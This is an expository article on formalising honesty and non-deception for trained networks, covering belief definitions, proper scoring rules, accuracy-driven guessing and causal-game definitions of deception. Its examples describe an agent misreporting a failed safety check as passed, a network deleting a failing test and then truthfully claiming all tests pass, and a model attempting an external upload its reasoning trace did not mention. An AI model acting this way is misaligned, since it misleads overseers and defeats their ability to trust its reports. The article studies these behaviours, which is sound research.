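# Formal definitions of honesty and non-deception for trained neural networks

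## What a formal statement of honesty has to contain

Honesty, for a person or a machine, means saying what one believes to be true. It became a technical problem in artificial intelligence once people began to act on the reports of language models and agents. Language models are programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce text, and agents are language models that can also run code, open files and use other tools. *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (Xiao, Wu et al., 2026) describes an agent that judges a required safety check to have failed and reports that it passed. The supervisor still has the authority to stop the work, but she doesn't know she has a reason to.

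A good score on a set of tests gives some reassurance that a system is honest. Some researchers also want a statement of honesty exact enough that a person could prove it of a particular system, as engineers can prove that some programs never divide by zero. This is hard for trained neural networks because their behaviour comes from weights adjusted on data, not from rules that a person wrote, and no programmer designated a part of the network to store the system's beliefs.

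The sentence to formalise is "the model reports what it believes". Take a network that has examined a program and outputs "The program is correct." Before anyone can decide whether the sentence holds of this network, someone has to fix what the network believes about the program, which claim its output makes, and on which occasions the belief and the claim must agree. In symbols, a network *f* is honest over a range *R* when

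$$\text{for every } x \in R \text{ and every } p \text{ with } A(x, f(x), p) \in \{0,1\}: \quad B_f(x,p) = A(x, f(x), p)$$

Here *x* is an input (the program's code and the request to check it), *f(x)* is the text the network outputs, and *p* is a proposition, a claim that is true or false, such as "the program is correct". The belief function *B* is 1 if the network, given *x*, believes *p*, 0 if it believes *p* is false, and undefined if it believes neither. The assertion rule *A* is 1 if the output, read in context, affirms *p*, 0 if it denies *p*, and undefined if it makes no claim about *p*. So wherever in *R* the network makes a claim, its belief has to match that claim. If the network picks its words partly at random, the condition applies to every output it could produce.

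Xiao and colleagues, working from software testing, give nearly the same definition. They define an "honesty bug" as a case in which faithful reporting is required and, for some proposition, the stance of the output differs from the stance of the model's own judgment at the moment of reporting. A network that first thinks a program sound, then finds a fault and reports it, is therefore not dishonest. Their definition differs from the schema above when the network has no belief. It compares only propositions on which both stances are definite, so an unfounded "The program is correct" is not a bug, whereas the schema counts it as a breach. This difference matters in practice because *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which compares a model's statements under pressure with its answers to neutral questions, has a "no belief" category for models whose neutral answers are inconsistent.

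A network that makes no claims satisfies either version, because it cannot contradict itself. The stronger definition in *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) requires a model to recognise what it knows and what it does not, and to be able to express that knowledge faithfully. A formula for this definition would need a further clause requiring the network to answer.

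### Which claim, and on which occasions

The assertion rule is nearly trivial for a plain yes-or-no answer, but the claim itself can still be ambiguous. "The program is correct" could mean that it passes its tests or that it does what its specification demands on every possible input, and a network might believe the weaker claim without the stronger. Philosophy offers limited help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) describes a commonly accepted account in which a speaker states *p* by using an expression that she believes has *p* as a standard meaning, intending her hearer to take her to be using it that way. This account makes the assertion rule depend on belief and intention, which the rule was supposed to avoid.

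Formal work relies on conventions about what counts as a claim. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) allows only questions that name a variable and answers that name one of its values. Xiao and colleagues count explicit affirmations and denials, but not implied claims, omissions or differences in confidence.

A definition of honesty also has to account for uncertainty. Friedl and colleagues point out that a question put to an uncertain agent can ask for an outright belief, a credence (a degree of belief from 0 to 1), an expected value or a best guess, and that the definition of honesty changes with the reading. They choose the best guess. Under that reading, a network with a credence of 0.6 that the program is correct is honest when it reports "The program is correct", and it would still be honest at 0.51.

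The range *R* excludes occasions when nobody expects candour. In the party game Werewolf, a player who is a werewolf may claim to be a villager, and Xiao and colleagues exclude such cases because the rules permit the pretence. Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, reproduced in *Constitutional adapters* (2026), states that Claude "only sincerely asserts things it believes to be true", where the word "sincerely" makes the same kind of exclusion. A formal statement has to replace "sincerely" with a condition on inputs. It also has to specify whether *R* covers only inputs like those in training or also distributional shifts, in which some variables of the environment behave differently than they did in training. A narrow range makes the statement easier to establish but less useful, because the supervisor will want to rely on the network in cases its developers did not foresee.

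### Truthfulness, honesty, lying and deception

Truthfulness means saying what is true, whatever the speaker believes. If the network has missed a bug in the program and says "The program is correct", its statement is untruthful but honest. Friedl and colleagues illustrate such sincere mistakes with two football referees. One relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time and repeats a call that happens to be wrong. The other is convinced that his linesmen take bribes and overrules an accurate report. Both say what they believe. The first referee lacked information that nobody in his position could have had, while the second had all the information he needed but was wrong about how the reports came about.

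An output can also be true but dishonest, as when the network thinks it has found a bug, outputs "The program is correct" anyway, and is wrong about the bug. A stock example in philosophy comes from Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, in which a prisoner, Pablo Ibbieta, tries to mislead his interrogators by naming a cemetery as his comrade's hiding place, and the comrade turns out to be there. In *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts*, Icard, Bourgne and colleagues (2026) call this an "erroneous lie", as distinct from an "objective lie", which is both dishonest and false. A test of accuracy would pass this network and fail one that honestly reported a mistaken belief, which is the wrong result for anyone deciding whether to trust the next report.

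The traditional definition of lying requires intent as well as dishonesty. The speaker makes a statement she believes false to another person, intending that person to believe it. The schema has no symbol for intention, so a network could breach it without lying in this sense, for instance if training had made it end every review with "The program is correct" out of habit. Some philosophers would drop the intent requirement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on lying quotes Roy Sorensen's view that lying is "just asserting what one does not believe". Lying in this sense is very close to a breach of the schema, and both cover the speaker who has no belief either way.

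Deception depends on what the hearer comes to believe. Traditionally, to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. Suppose the network deletes the one failing test and then outputs "Every test in the suite passes." The sentence is true and the network believes it, so the output satisfies the honesty schema, but it misleads the supervisor into concluding that the program works. Philosophers call a truthful statement meant to mislead a palter. Conversely, Ibbieta, in Sartre's story "The Wall," lied about where his comrade was but did not deceive his interrogators, because the comrade happened to be where he said.

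Proving that a network meets the schema would therefore not prove that it never deceives, and definitions of deception differ on what a proof of non-deception would have to rule out. Some philosophers allow inadvertent deception, which would include the sincere mistake about the bug. Thomas Carson's definition, also in the encyclopedia's entry, requires intention, but the deceiver does not have to think the belief she causes is false, only not to hold it herself. Anthropic's constitution counts attempts to create a false belief, whether or not they succeed, when the other person has not consented to the belief and would not if they understood what was happening.

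### Why belief is the hard part

Philosophers explain what a belief is in two broad ways. On representational accounts, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes them, believing something means having an inner state with that content, which one recalls when it is relevant and uses in inference and planning. A simple model would be a robot that stored a sentence meaning "water is H2O" and used it whenever someone asked about water. To apply this account to the code reviewer, an investigator would look inside the network for a state that means "this program is correct" and that the network uses in working out what to do next.

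Dispositional accounts define belief by what the believer does and would do. The network believes the program correct if it would recommend releasing the program, decline to spend more time debugging, and treat a crash report as surprising. Its internal workings matter only insofar as they produce this pattern. The encyclopedia's example is Rudolfo, an alien who settles in the United States and becomes a tax lawyer. It seems natural to credit him with beliefs about tax deadlines even if nobody knows what is in his head.

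Both accounts have known weaknesses that matter for honesty. Behaviour depends on desires as well as beliefs, so someone who expects rain takes an umbrella only if she minds getting wet. People also conceal their beliefs. The encyclopedia gives the example of a Muscovite in 1937 who thinks Stalin's purges are wrong but behaves as though he did not. Similarly, when a network hides a bug, the behaviour used to infer its belief may be the same behaviour being tested for honesty. A formal definition can have the same problem. If the belief function repeats whatever the network asserts, the two sides of the schema are equal by definition and every network counts as honest. A useful belief function has to draw on something other than the output it will be used to judge.

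Representational accounts avoid that circle, but they rely on an assumption about how minds are built. In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel objects that they commit to too much about cognitive architecture and leave unclear which specific representations play the causal role. This objection matters in practice for a trained network, because the investigator must say which of its many numbers make up the belief.

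*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2025) argues that a language model's internal states are a better place to look for its beliefs than its behaviour. One can ask a person to bet on whether a program works, but a language model cannot collect its winnings, and it is unclear whether it would care about them. Its behaviour is therefore weak evidence of belief, whereas researchers can read and alter every internal value. The paper proposes four criteria that an internal state must meet to count as belief-like. The argument that behaviour is weak evidence has itself weakened as models have become agents, because a model that edits files and runs tests leaves many more actions to interpret than one that only answers questions.

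Neither account of belief is generally accepted for machines. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) surveys theories of belief from dispositional to representational and finds that language agents can have beliefs under almost all of them. Friedl and colleagues, who need the notion for their theorems, call attributing belief to artificial agents controversial and try to stay neutral. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), which examines whether a model's elicited beliefs predict its other outputs, concedes that a sceptic could accept all its results and still deny that they are evidence of belief.

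### A notation for who sees what

Much of the formal work uses causal influence diagrams, graphs of chance events, decisions and utilities in which arrows show causes and what the decision-maker can see. Circles stand for chance events, squares for decisions and diamonds for utilities. Three nodes are enough for the code reviewer. Let *Y* be whether the program is correct, *D* the network's answer, and *U* its reward, which is 1 if the answer matches the fact and 0 if it does not. Arrows run from *Y* to *U* and from *D* to *U*, because the reward depends on both. A further arrow from *Y* to *D* would mean that the network can see whether the program is correct, perhaps because the program has only a few possible inputs and the network has tried them all. The rule by which the network picks an answer, given what it sees, is its policy, written π, and with the arrow in place the diagram fixes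 the probability of every outcome:

$$\Pr(y,d,u) = \Pr(y)\,\pi(d \mid y)\,\Pr(u \mid y,d)$$

If 70% of programs are correct, a network with the arrow can give the right answer every time and earn an average reward of 1. Without the arrow, its best policy is always to answer "correct", which earns 0.7. If a distributional shift then cuts the share of correct programs to 20%, the network with the arrow can keep its policy. The network without it earns 0.2 if it keeps its policy and 0.8 if it switches to always answering "faulty".

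Friedl and colleagues represent belief with two such diagrams, one of the world as it is and one of the world as the agent takes it to be. In the true diagram of the suspicious referee's match, an arrow runs from the offside player to the linesman's report. That arrow is missing from the referee's own diagram, so he learns nothing from the report. He believes whatever his own diagram makes probable, a definition exact enough to prove theorems about. To apply it to a given trained network, one would still have to show that the network has a diagram of this kind, and which one.

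### Three questions for every attempt

Xiao and colleagues treat the thinking trace, the intermediate reasoning text that a model writes before its answer, as the most direct evidence of what the model believes. In their example, an agent's trace ends by noting that one test failed, but the agent reports that all tests passed. This supports a verdict of dishonesty if the trace reflects the judgment behind the report, which they state as an assumption. They also cite a case, reported by the AI company Cohere, in which a model attempted an external upload although its trace described responding without using any tools.

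A formal statement of honesty must specify which inputs it covers. A verdict like the one above concerns a single run, whereas the schema concerns every input in *R*. One clear conflict therefore refutes the schema, but however many runs show no conflict, an untested input in *R* could still produce one.

A formal statement of honesty has to be one that someone could show to be true or false of a particular network. Without the agent's trace in the example, we could still tell from the log that a test failed, but not what the agent judged when it wrote its report. Xiao and colleagues would then record the result as inconclusive. Computer scientists met this problem long before language models, when they designed standard languages for software agents to exchange messages. As Icard and colleagues recount, one such standard, FIPA-ACL, allowed an agent to "inform" another of something only if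 it believed it, but outsiders could not verify compliance because belief is a private state. In *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language*, Wooldridge (1999) explicitly asked how anyone can determine whether a program that claims to conform to the standard does so. Some later designers avoided the problem by rewriting the rules in terms of public commitments instead of belief, but a definition of honesty can't leave belief out.

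## Scoring rules that make honest forecasts pay

A human forecaster's credence is as private as a network's, but she can be paid in a way that rewards her for reporting it, even if nobody else knows what it is. Her payment depends only on the probability she announces and what then happens. Statisticians call the payment formula a strictly proper scoring rule if she can maximize her expected payment only by announcing her own credence. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the general idea back at least to work by Good in 1952. By the 1970s, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), such rules had become a principled method of assessing forecasts in meteorology, economics and psychology.

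### The proof for a yes-or-no question

Suppose a code reviewer has credence *q* that a program is correct and reports the probability *r*. Someone later establishes the fact, written *y*, which is 1 if the program is correct and 0 if it is not. The Brier score, which Brier proposed in 1950, charges her a loss of (*r* − *y*)². By her own lights, her expected loss is

$$q(1-r)^2 + (1-q)r^2 = (r-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

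To get from left to right, expand the left side to *r*² − 2*qr* + *q*, then add and subtract *q*². The term *q*(1 − *q*) comes from her own uncertainty, and no choice of report affects it. The term (*r* − *q*)² is zero if she reports her credence and positive if she reports anything else, so the honest report is the only best one. (Gneiting and Raftery add up the squared errors on both outcomes, which doubles every loss and leaves the best report where it was.)

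A forecaster with a credence of 0.7 expects to lose 0.21 if she reports 0.7, 0.25 if she reports 0.5 and 0.30 if she claims certainty.

A linear rule encourages exaggeration. It rewards the forecaster with the probability she gave to the actual outcome, which is *r* if the program is correct and 1 − *r* if it is not. Her expected reward is then *qr* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *r*). At a credence of 0.7 this is 0.3 + 0.4*r*, which is highest at *r* = 1. Honestly reporting 0.7 gives an expected reward of 0.58, while reporting 1 gives 0.70. A forecaster who wants to maximize her expected reward will therefore exaggerate unless her credence is 0, one half or 1. The table gives her expected score under both rules and under the logarithmic rule, which penalizes her by minus the logarithm of the probability she gave to the actual outcome.

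| Report, at a credence of 0.7 | Brier loss | Logarithmic loss | Linear reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 0.30 | infinite | 0.70 |

Gneiting and Raftery prove a theorem that, apart from some technical conditions, gives all the strictly proper scoring rules. Let *G* be any function on the probabilities from 0 to 1 whose graph bends upward throughout, and let *G*′ be its slope. A forecaster who reports *r* scores *G*(*r*) + (1 − *r*)*G*′(*r*) if the event happens and *G*(*r*) − *rG*′(*r*) if it does not. If her credence is *q*, her expected score is *G*(*r*) + (*q* − *r*)*G*′(*r*), which is the height at *q* of the line tangent to the curve at *r*. This line lies below the curve everywhere except at *r*, so she maximizes her expected score by reporting *q*. The Brier score comes from *G*(*p*) = *p*² − *p*.

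A scoring rule is proper if the honest report is one of the best reports, and strictly proper if it is the only best one. A rule that gave every report the same score would therefore be proper, but not strictly proper. The same is true of the zero-one score, which gives 1 if the outcome to which the forecaster assigned the highest probability occurs, and 0 otherwise. Our reviewer's expected score is 0.7 whether she reports 0.51, 0.7 or 1, so she has no reason to lie but also no reason to report her exact probability.

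Small changes can also make a proper scoring rule improper. Meteorologists often express a forecaster's score as an improvement on a reference forecast, such as the historical average for that date. Gneiting and Raftery warn that these "skill scores" are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper.

The incentive to be honest is weak when the report is close to the forecaster's credence. Under the Brier score, a reviewer with credence 0.7 who reports 0.8 expects to lose only 0.01 more than if she reported 0.7. If she also gains from a high report, say 0.2 units for each unit of probability because her employer wants the program released, then 0.8 becomes her best report. The theorem assumes that the forecaster cares about nothing her report affects except her score.

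### One answer in place of a probability

People usually ask a language model which of several things is true and expect one answer, not a probability. In statistics, a scoring rule elicits a feature of a forecaster's beliefs if reporting that feature is the only way to get the best expected score. Squared error elicits the mean, and absolute error elicits the median.

When the possible values form a list, a rule that gives one point for the right answer and none for a wrong one elicits the mode, the most probable value. Suppose the reviewer thinks a crash came from a memory leak with probability 0.45, from a timeout with probability 0.35 and from bad input with probability 0.20. Those are also her expected scores for the three answers, so she names the memory leak. Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler (2021), in *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?*, note that this is essentially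 the only rule that elicits the mode for such distributions. It rewards exactly what Friedl and colleagues mean by honesty, the report of a best guess. With more than two candidates, though, she may think her best guess is more likely wrong than right, as with the memory leak at 0.45.

The rule fails for quantities that vary continuously. Heinrich proved in 2014 that no scoring rule elicits the mode if the forecaster's distribution can be any distribution on the real line that has a density. The problem is that a narrow peak can determine the mode while carrying too little probability to noticeably change the expected payment under any scoring rule. For example, the reviewer might spread her belief about when a server will fail evenly over the next ten hours, except for one chance in ten thousand that she concentrates on a window of a millionth of an hour around the three-hour mark. Her probability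 density is about 100 per hour in that window and 0.1 elsewhere, so the mode is at three hours, though she is nearly certain that the server will not fail then.

Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler proved that the mode cannot be elicited even when the distributions are restricted to continuous densities with only one local maximum, a case Heinrich's proof does not cover. They pick two points in an interval and construct two sequences of single-peaked densities, one with its peak at each point, that both flatten out towards the uniform distribution on the interval. A rule that elicits the mode must give the first point the better expected score throughout one sequence and the second point the better expected score throughout the other. In the limit, the two reports must therefore have the same expected score. Since this holds for every interval, the rule must score all reports equally, so it elicits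 nothing. Dearborn and Frongillo (2018), in *On the Indirect Elicitability of the Mode and Modal Interval*, had already ruled out eliciting a few better-behaved quantities and computing the mode from them.

For honesty, the practical damage is limited because a question can offer a list of answers. For example, giving one point for a correct reply to "In which hour will the server fail?" elicits the most probable answer. However, the best guess then depends on how the questioner divided up the possibilities.

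### Why tests of accuracy reward guessing

The most common way to grade a language model is to give one point for a right answer and zero for anything else, including "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that under this scheme the best response is never to abstain, whatever the test-taker believes about the answers, because any answer with some chance of being right has a positive expected score and an abstention scores zero.

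When asked for Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, DeepSeek-V3, an openly available language model, gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. A date picked at random has an expected score of 1/365, which is still higher than the zero for declining to answer.

Over a whole test, this effect can change how models rank. Suppose two models both know the answers to 700 of 1,000 questions. One responds "I don't know" to the other 300. The other guesses and gets one in ten of them right, for a total of 730 correct answers and 270 false ones. The guesser scores three percentage points higher, so a developer who picks models by accuracy will choose it. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten widely used evaluations they examined grade this way, with no credit for admitting ignorance. Georgia Tech announced the same four researchers' article in *Nature*, *Evaluating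 Large Language Models for Accuracy Incentivizes Hallucinations*.

Their remedy is to penalise wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds some threshold *t*, and a mistake would cost *t*/(1 − *t*) points. With confidence *c*, the expected score of an answer is

$$c - (1-c)\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{c-t}{1-t}$$

and this is positive exactly when *c* is greater than *t*. A threshold of 0.5 means a penalty of 1 point, and 0.9 means 9. (For 0.75 the formula gives 3; the preprint prints 2, which corresponds to a threshold of two thirds.) With a penalty of 1 the guesser in the example scores 460 and the model that abstained keeps its 700.

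The guesser's low-confidence answers are honest if the questions ask for a best guess and dishonest if they ask for outright belief. Accuracy scoring rewards honesty in the first sense and penalizes it in the second. The remedy is for each question to specify how confident the network should be before answering. An evaluator can then ask the same questions at several thresholds and check whether the network's error rate on the questions it answers falls as it should as the threshold rises. This tests the network's choices about when to answer, but not whether it believes its answers.

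### Questions whose answer nobody checks

All of these rules require an answer key, but Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in *Science* in 2004, does not. Each respondent gives her own answer and predicts how the other respondents will answer. An answer's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to the geometric average of its predicted shares, so an answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted. A separate logarithmic score rewards accurate predictions.

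Honest answers get higher expected scores because people take their own opinion as evidence about other people's. Suppose the question is whether a piece of code is readable, and all the respondents start out thinking it equally likely that 80% of programmers would find it readable or that only 40% would. A programmer who finds it readable now thinks 80% is twice as likely as 40%, and predicts that 67% will say yes. One who finds it unreadable predicts 50%. If the true share is 80%, "yes" scores 0.24 and "no" scores −0.59. If it is 40%, "yes" scores −0.34 and "no" scores 0.34. So the programmer who finds the code readable expects to score 0.05 by saying "yes" and −0.28 by saying "no". The one who finds it unreadable expects 0.11 for "no" and −0.19 for "yes".

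The guarantee is weaker than that of a scoring rule. It assumes many respondents who share the same starting beliefs, and honesty is the best policy only for a respondent who expects the others to be honest. This is a serious limitation if the respondents are copies of one trained network. Copies that see the same input have no separate opinions to compare, and if training has taught them all the same false answer, each would be right to expect the others to give it.

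### Rewarding a report and training a reporter

The Bayesian truth serum and the Brier score both assume a forecaster who already has a credence and already wants the reward. Reinforcement learning trains a network by sampling its outputs, computing a reward for each, and adjusting the weights so that highly rewarded outputs become more likely. This does not require the network to represent the reward, let alone want it. Training itself determines what the network pursues, if it pursues anything.

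The choice of reward still matters, because training adjusts the weights to increase it. Suppose a network assigns probabilities to a list of options, picks one at random according to those probabilities, and gets 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Its expected reward is the probability it put on the right option, which is the linear rule again. *SanSi* (2026), which describes a model trained on decisions of this kind, concludes that such a reward "trains the answer, not the probability", and *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) predicts that it leads to overconfidence. If the reward is reduced by the probability the network gave to the option it picked, the average adjustment to the weights follows the slope of half the Brier score, and the optimum is the honest distribution.

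Language models can also state their confidence in words. In 2025, Damani and colleagues proposed training a model to give an answer and a confidence *c*. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the reward as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier loss on *c*. If the answer has probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is *p*² − (*c* − *p*)². For any answer, this is highest when *c* = *p*, and since *p*² grows with *p*, the model maximizes its expected reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

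Combining a reward for correctness with one for calibrated confidence can favor deliberately wrong answers. With a logarithmic loss in place of the Brier loss, a model whose best answer has a probability of 0.6 expects a total reward of −0.07 for giving that answer with honest confidence, but zero for giving an answer it knows is wrong with zero confidence. A bounded loss can also cause this problem, although the *Hitchhiker's Guide* credits the Brier score's safety to its being bounded. Doubling the Brier loss, for example, favors a deliberately wrong answer whenever the model's best answer has a probability below one half. The logarithmic loss causes the problem at any positive weight, because for sufficiently improbable answers the expected penalty exceeds the expected reward for correctness. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*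 (2026) lists two recent training rewards that are not proper, one of them based on the absolute gap between confidence and a smoothed measure of accuracy.

Developers can also reward abstention directly. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), moderate rewards for "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models.

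These methods can make a network's stated confidence well calibrated, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with confidence 0.7 are right. But calibration depends on how reports match outcomes, while honesty depends on how they match beliefs. Suppose an overconfident forecaster has credence 0.9 on a certain kind of question but is right only 70% of the time. Her honest report of 0.9 gives an average Brier loss of 0.25, while a report of 0.7 would give 0.21. The theorem implies that she will report 0.9, because she calculates her expected score using her own credence. Training uses the actual scores, so it pushes the report towards 0.7. If her credence moves too, she becomes a better-informed and honest forecaster. If only the report moves, she becomes a dishonest forecaster with a better score, and the score can't be used to tell which of the two happened.

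Developers also can't score every question people want answered. Friedl and colleagues use the example of a weather reporter trained on measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Nobody measures sunshine, so no reward can depend directly on whether the reporter is right about it. A human forecaster would lose the incentive to answer that one question honestly. A network's answers about sunshine depend on how its training on other questions generalises. A network that reports its best guess and one that reports whatever the developers would judge correct might have earned the same rewards throughout training.

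A network receives no score once training ends. A forecaster whose payments stopped would lose her reason to be honest, though she might stay honest out of habit. A network might too, but that would depend on what training had put into its weights, which a theorem about the scoring rule does not cover. Friedl and colleagues go further and prove that feedback on behaviour alone, even if it is never mistaken, cannot guarantee an honest agent.

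## Deception defined in causal games

Scoring rules work for a forecaster who cares only about her score. A reviewer whose employer wants the program released also cares whether her supervisor approves it, and a false report may be the easiest way to get that approval. Analysing her incentives requires a model with two decision-makers, one of whom acts on what the other reveals.

Ward, Everitt, Toni and Belardinelli defined deception in models of this kind in *Honesty is the Best Policy* (2023). They used structural causal games, which are causal influence diagrams with more than one agent. Each decision and each utility belongs to one agent, and each agent chooses its policy to maximise its own expected utility. The game starts with a randomly drawn setting, which fixes everything random in the game. The setting and the agents' policies then determine everything else.

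Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate the definition in three clauses. An agent *S* deceives an agent *T* about a proposition *p* if

1. *S* intentionally causes *T*'s decision;
2. *T* believes *p*, and *p* is false;
3. *S* does not believe *p*.

The definition does not require *S* to make a false statement. Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, use it to decide which research projects count as research on deception, and note that it also covers true statements and strategic omissions. The network that deletes a failing test and then truthfully reports that every test passes can therefore count as deceiving its supervisor.

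The 2023 definition uses the words "believes" and "intentionally", but it defines both by how the agent is disposed to behave, so applying them doesn't require looking inside the agent. It applies only to agents, meaning systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently.

### Belief and intention as patterns of behaviour

An agent believes *p* if it acts as though it had observed that *p* is true, and would have acted differently had it observed that *p* is false. Write *d* for the agent's actual decision, and $d_p$ and $d_{\neg p}$ for the decisions it would make after observing that *p* is true and that *p* is false. The agent believes *p* when

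$$d = d_p \quad \text{and} \quad d \neq d_{\neg p}$$

By this test, a supervisor who approves a release believes the program is correct if she would approve it after seeing a proof of correctness but refuse after seeing a bug. If a deadline would make her approve it even after seeing the bug, she does not count as having a belief about its correctness under the test. Starace and colleagues call beliefs in such cases unidentifiable from behaviour. No agent can believe both *p* and its negation, because believing the negation would require *d* to equal $d_{\neg p}$.

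In this account of intention, whether an agent intends an outcome depends on what it would do if that outcome were certain anyway. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, give the example of Bob, who burns down his garage to collect the insurance, which also destroys Alice's car. If the insurer were certain to pay anyway, Bob would leave the garage alone, so he intended to collect the money. If the car were certain to burn anyway, he would still set the fire, so he did not intend to destroy it.

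Their formal definition compares the agent's policy π with alternatives $\hat\pi$ from a reference set, the policies it could have followed instead. Let *O* be the outcome in question and *W* a set of settings. The agent intends the outcome in the settings *W* if, for some alternative,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\big[U_{O_\pi \mid W}\big]$$

and no smaller set of settings would do. The left side is what the agent expects to earn from its own policy. The right side is what it would expect from the alternative if, in the settings *W*, someone held the outcome at the value it has under π. When the inequality holds, getting that outcome is the agent's reason for preferring π.

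Requiring the smallest set of settings stops the definition from counting lucky outcomes as intended. A spy who sends false signals to lure submarines into a minefield does not intend the loss of a submarine that never received the signal and chose that direction at random. The full definition also lets an agent intend several outcomes jointly. It must do so to handle cases like Alice's, who gives to charity to help others, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction, but would keep her money if she got only one of these benefits.

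Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if its decision actually causes that outcome in the agent's own model of the world. An earlier definition by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner lacked this property and implied, for example, that a video recommender intended its user to fall asleep with the app running because that was the best outcome for the recommender, even though the recommender could not influence whether the user fell asleep.

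### The war game

Sahbane and colleagues illustrate the definition with a game between a signaller, *S*, and a potential attacker, *T*. *S* is strong with probability 0.9 and weak with probability 0.1, and only *S* can see which. *S* either defends or retreats. *T* sees this choice and then either attacks or holds back. *S* gets 2 if *T* holds back. It also gets 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak. *T* gets 1 for attacking a weak *S* or leaving a strong one alone, and nothing otherwise.

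Suppose *T* attacks only if *S* retreats. Then *S* earns the following.

| Type of *S* | Probability | *S* defends, *T* holds back | *S* retreats, *T* attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.9 | 3 | 0 |
| Weak | 0.1 | 2 | 1 |

Under the honest policy, *S* defends if it is strong and retreats if it is weak, which earns 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8 on average. Always defending earns 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9, so *S* always defends.

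*T* cannot do better either. Both types of *S* defend, so seeing *S* defend leaves *T*'s credence that *S* is strong at 0.9. Holding back earns *T* 0.9 on average, and attacking would earn it 0.1. The two policies are a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither agent can gain by changing only its own policy. If *S* followed the honest policy, *T* would always choose correctly and earn 1, so *S* gains 0.1 from hiding its type and *T* loses 0.1.

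Let *p* be the proposition that *S* is strong. When *S* is strong, *p* is true, so *T* has no false belief about it. We therefore only need to check the case where *S* is weak.

*T* believes *p* in this case. It holds back, as it would if it had observed that *S* was strong, and it would have attacked if it had observed that *S* was weak. Since *S* is weak, the belief is false.

*S* also intentionally causes *T* to hold back, taking the honest policy as the alternative. If *T* were certain to hold back when *S* is weak, the honest policy would earn 3 for both types, which is more than 2.9. A guarantee that applied only when *S* is strong would make no difference, because *T* never attacks a strong *S* that defends. The smallest set *W* therefore contains only the setting in which *S* is weak, so *S* intends *T* to hold back only in that setting.

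It remains to check that *S* does not believe *p*, the proposition that *S* is strong. Sahbane and colleagues write that *S* "does not believe that X = weak", where *X* is the type of *S*, but the clause should concern X = strong. The test does not attribute a belief in *p* to *S*, because *S* defends whatever its type and so would not have acted differently if it had observed that *p* was false. For the same reason, the test does not attribute to *S* the belief that it is weak, even though *S* observes that it is weak.

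It is also debatable whether *T* has a false belief. In equilibrium *T* has a credence of 0.9 that *S* is strong, which is right given what *T* can see, and watching *S* defend does not change it. The test counts this credence as an outright belief because *T* has to attack or hold back, and it would do the same if *T*'s credence were 0.51. One could reasonably say that *S* conceals its weakness from *T* without deceiving *T*.

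### Trying every setting

Sahbane and colleagues wrote a program that applies the definition. Its inputs are a game, the policies of both agents, a reference policy for *S* and a proposition. For each setting, it computes whether *S* intends to cause *T*'s decision, whether each agent believes the proposition, and whether the proposition is true. It reports deception if any setting satisfies all the clauses. Given the policy of always defending in the war game, it reports deception when *S* is weak but not when *S* is strong.

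Sahbane and colleagues call the program sound and complete because it tries every setting. In a game this small, it can establish that a policy never deceives anyone about a given proposition. The range *R* in the honesty schema corresponds to the full list of settings.

The result depends on the reference policy, however. Suppose always defending is compared with always retreating instead of with the honest policy. Even if *T* were certain to hold back, always retreating would earn only 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 2.1, less than the 2.9 from always defending. A check that held only *T*'s decision fixed would therefore find no intention, although it finds intention when the reference is the honest policy.

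The number of settings also doubles with each additional yes-or-no fact, so thirty facts give more than a billion. Sahbane and colleagues suggest sampling settings at random in larger problems. But if a policy deceives in only one of a million equally likely settings, a random sample of a thousand will miss it about 99.9% of the time.

### Two remedies

Sahbane and colleagues used the war game and a second small game to compare two ways of training *S* not to deceive. One, path-specific objectives, removes *S*'s incentive to influence *T*. Before training, the designer deletes the arrow from *S*'s action to *T*'s decision and gives *T* a stand-in policy that does not depend on *S*'s action. In the war game, *S* is then rewarded only for the action that suits its type, so it learns the honest policy and earns 2.8 in the original game.

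This works because a weak *S* happens to prefer retreating. If both types preferred defending, *S* would learn to always defend, and *T* would have the same false belief when *S* was weak. The definition would not count this as deception, because *S* would no longer be defending in order to influence *T*. The method also removes good influence. Sahbane and colleagues point out that an agent trained this way will not try to persuade, teach or coordinate with a human.

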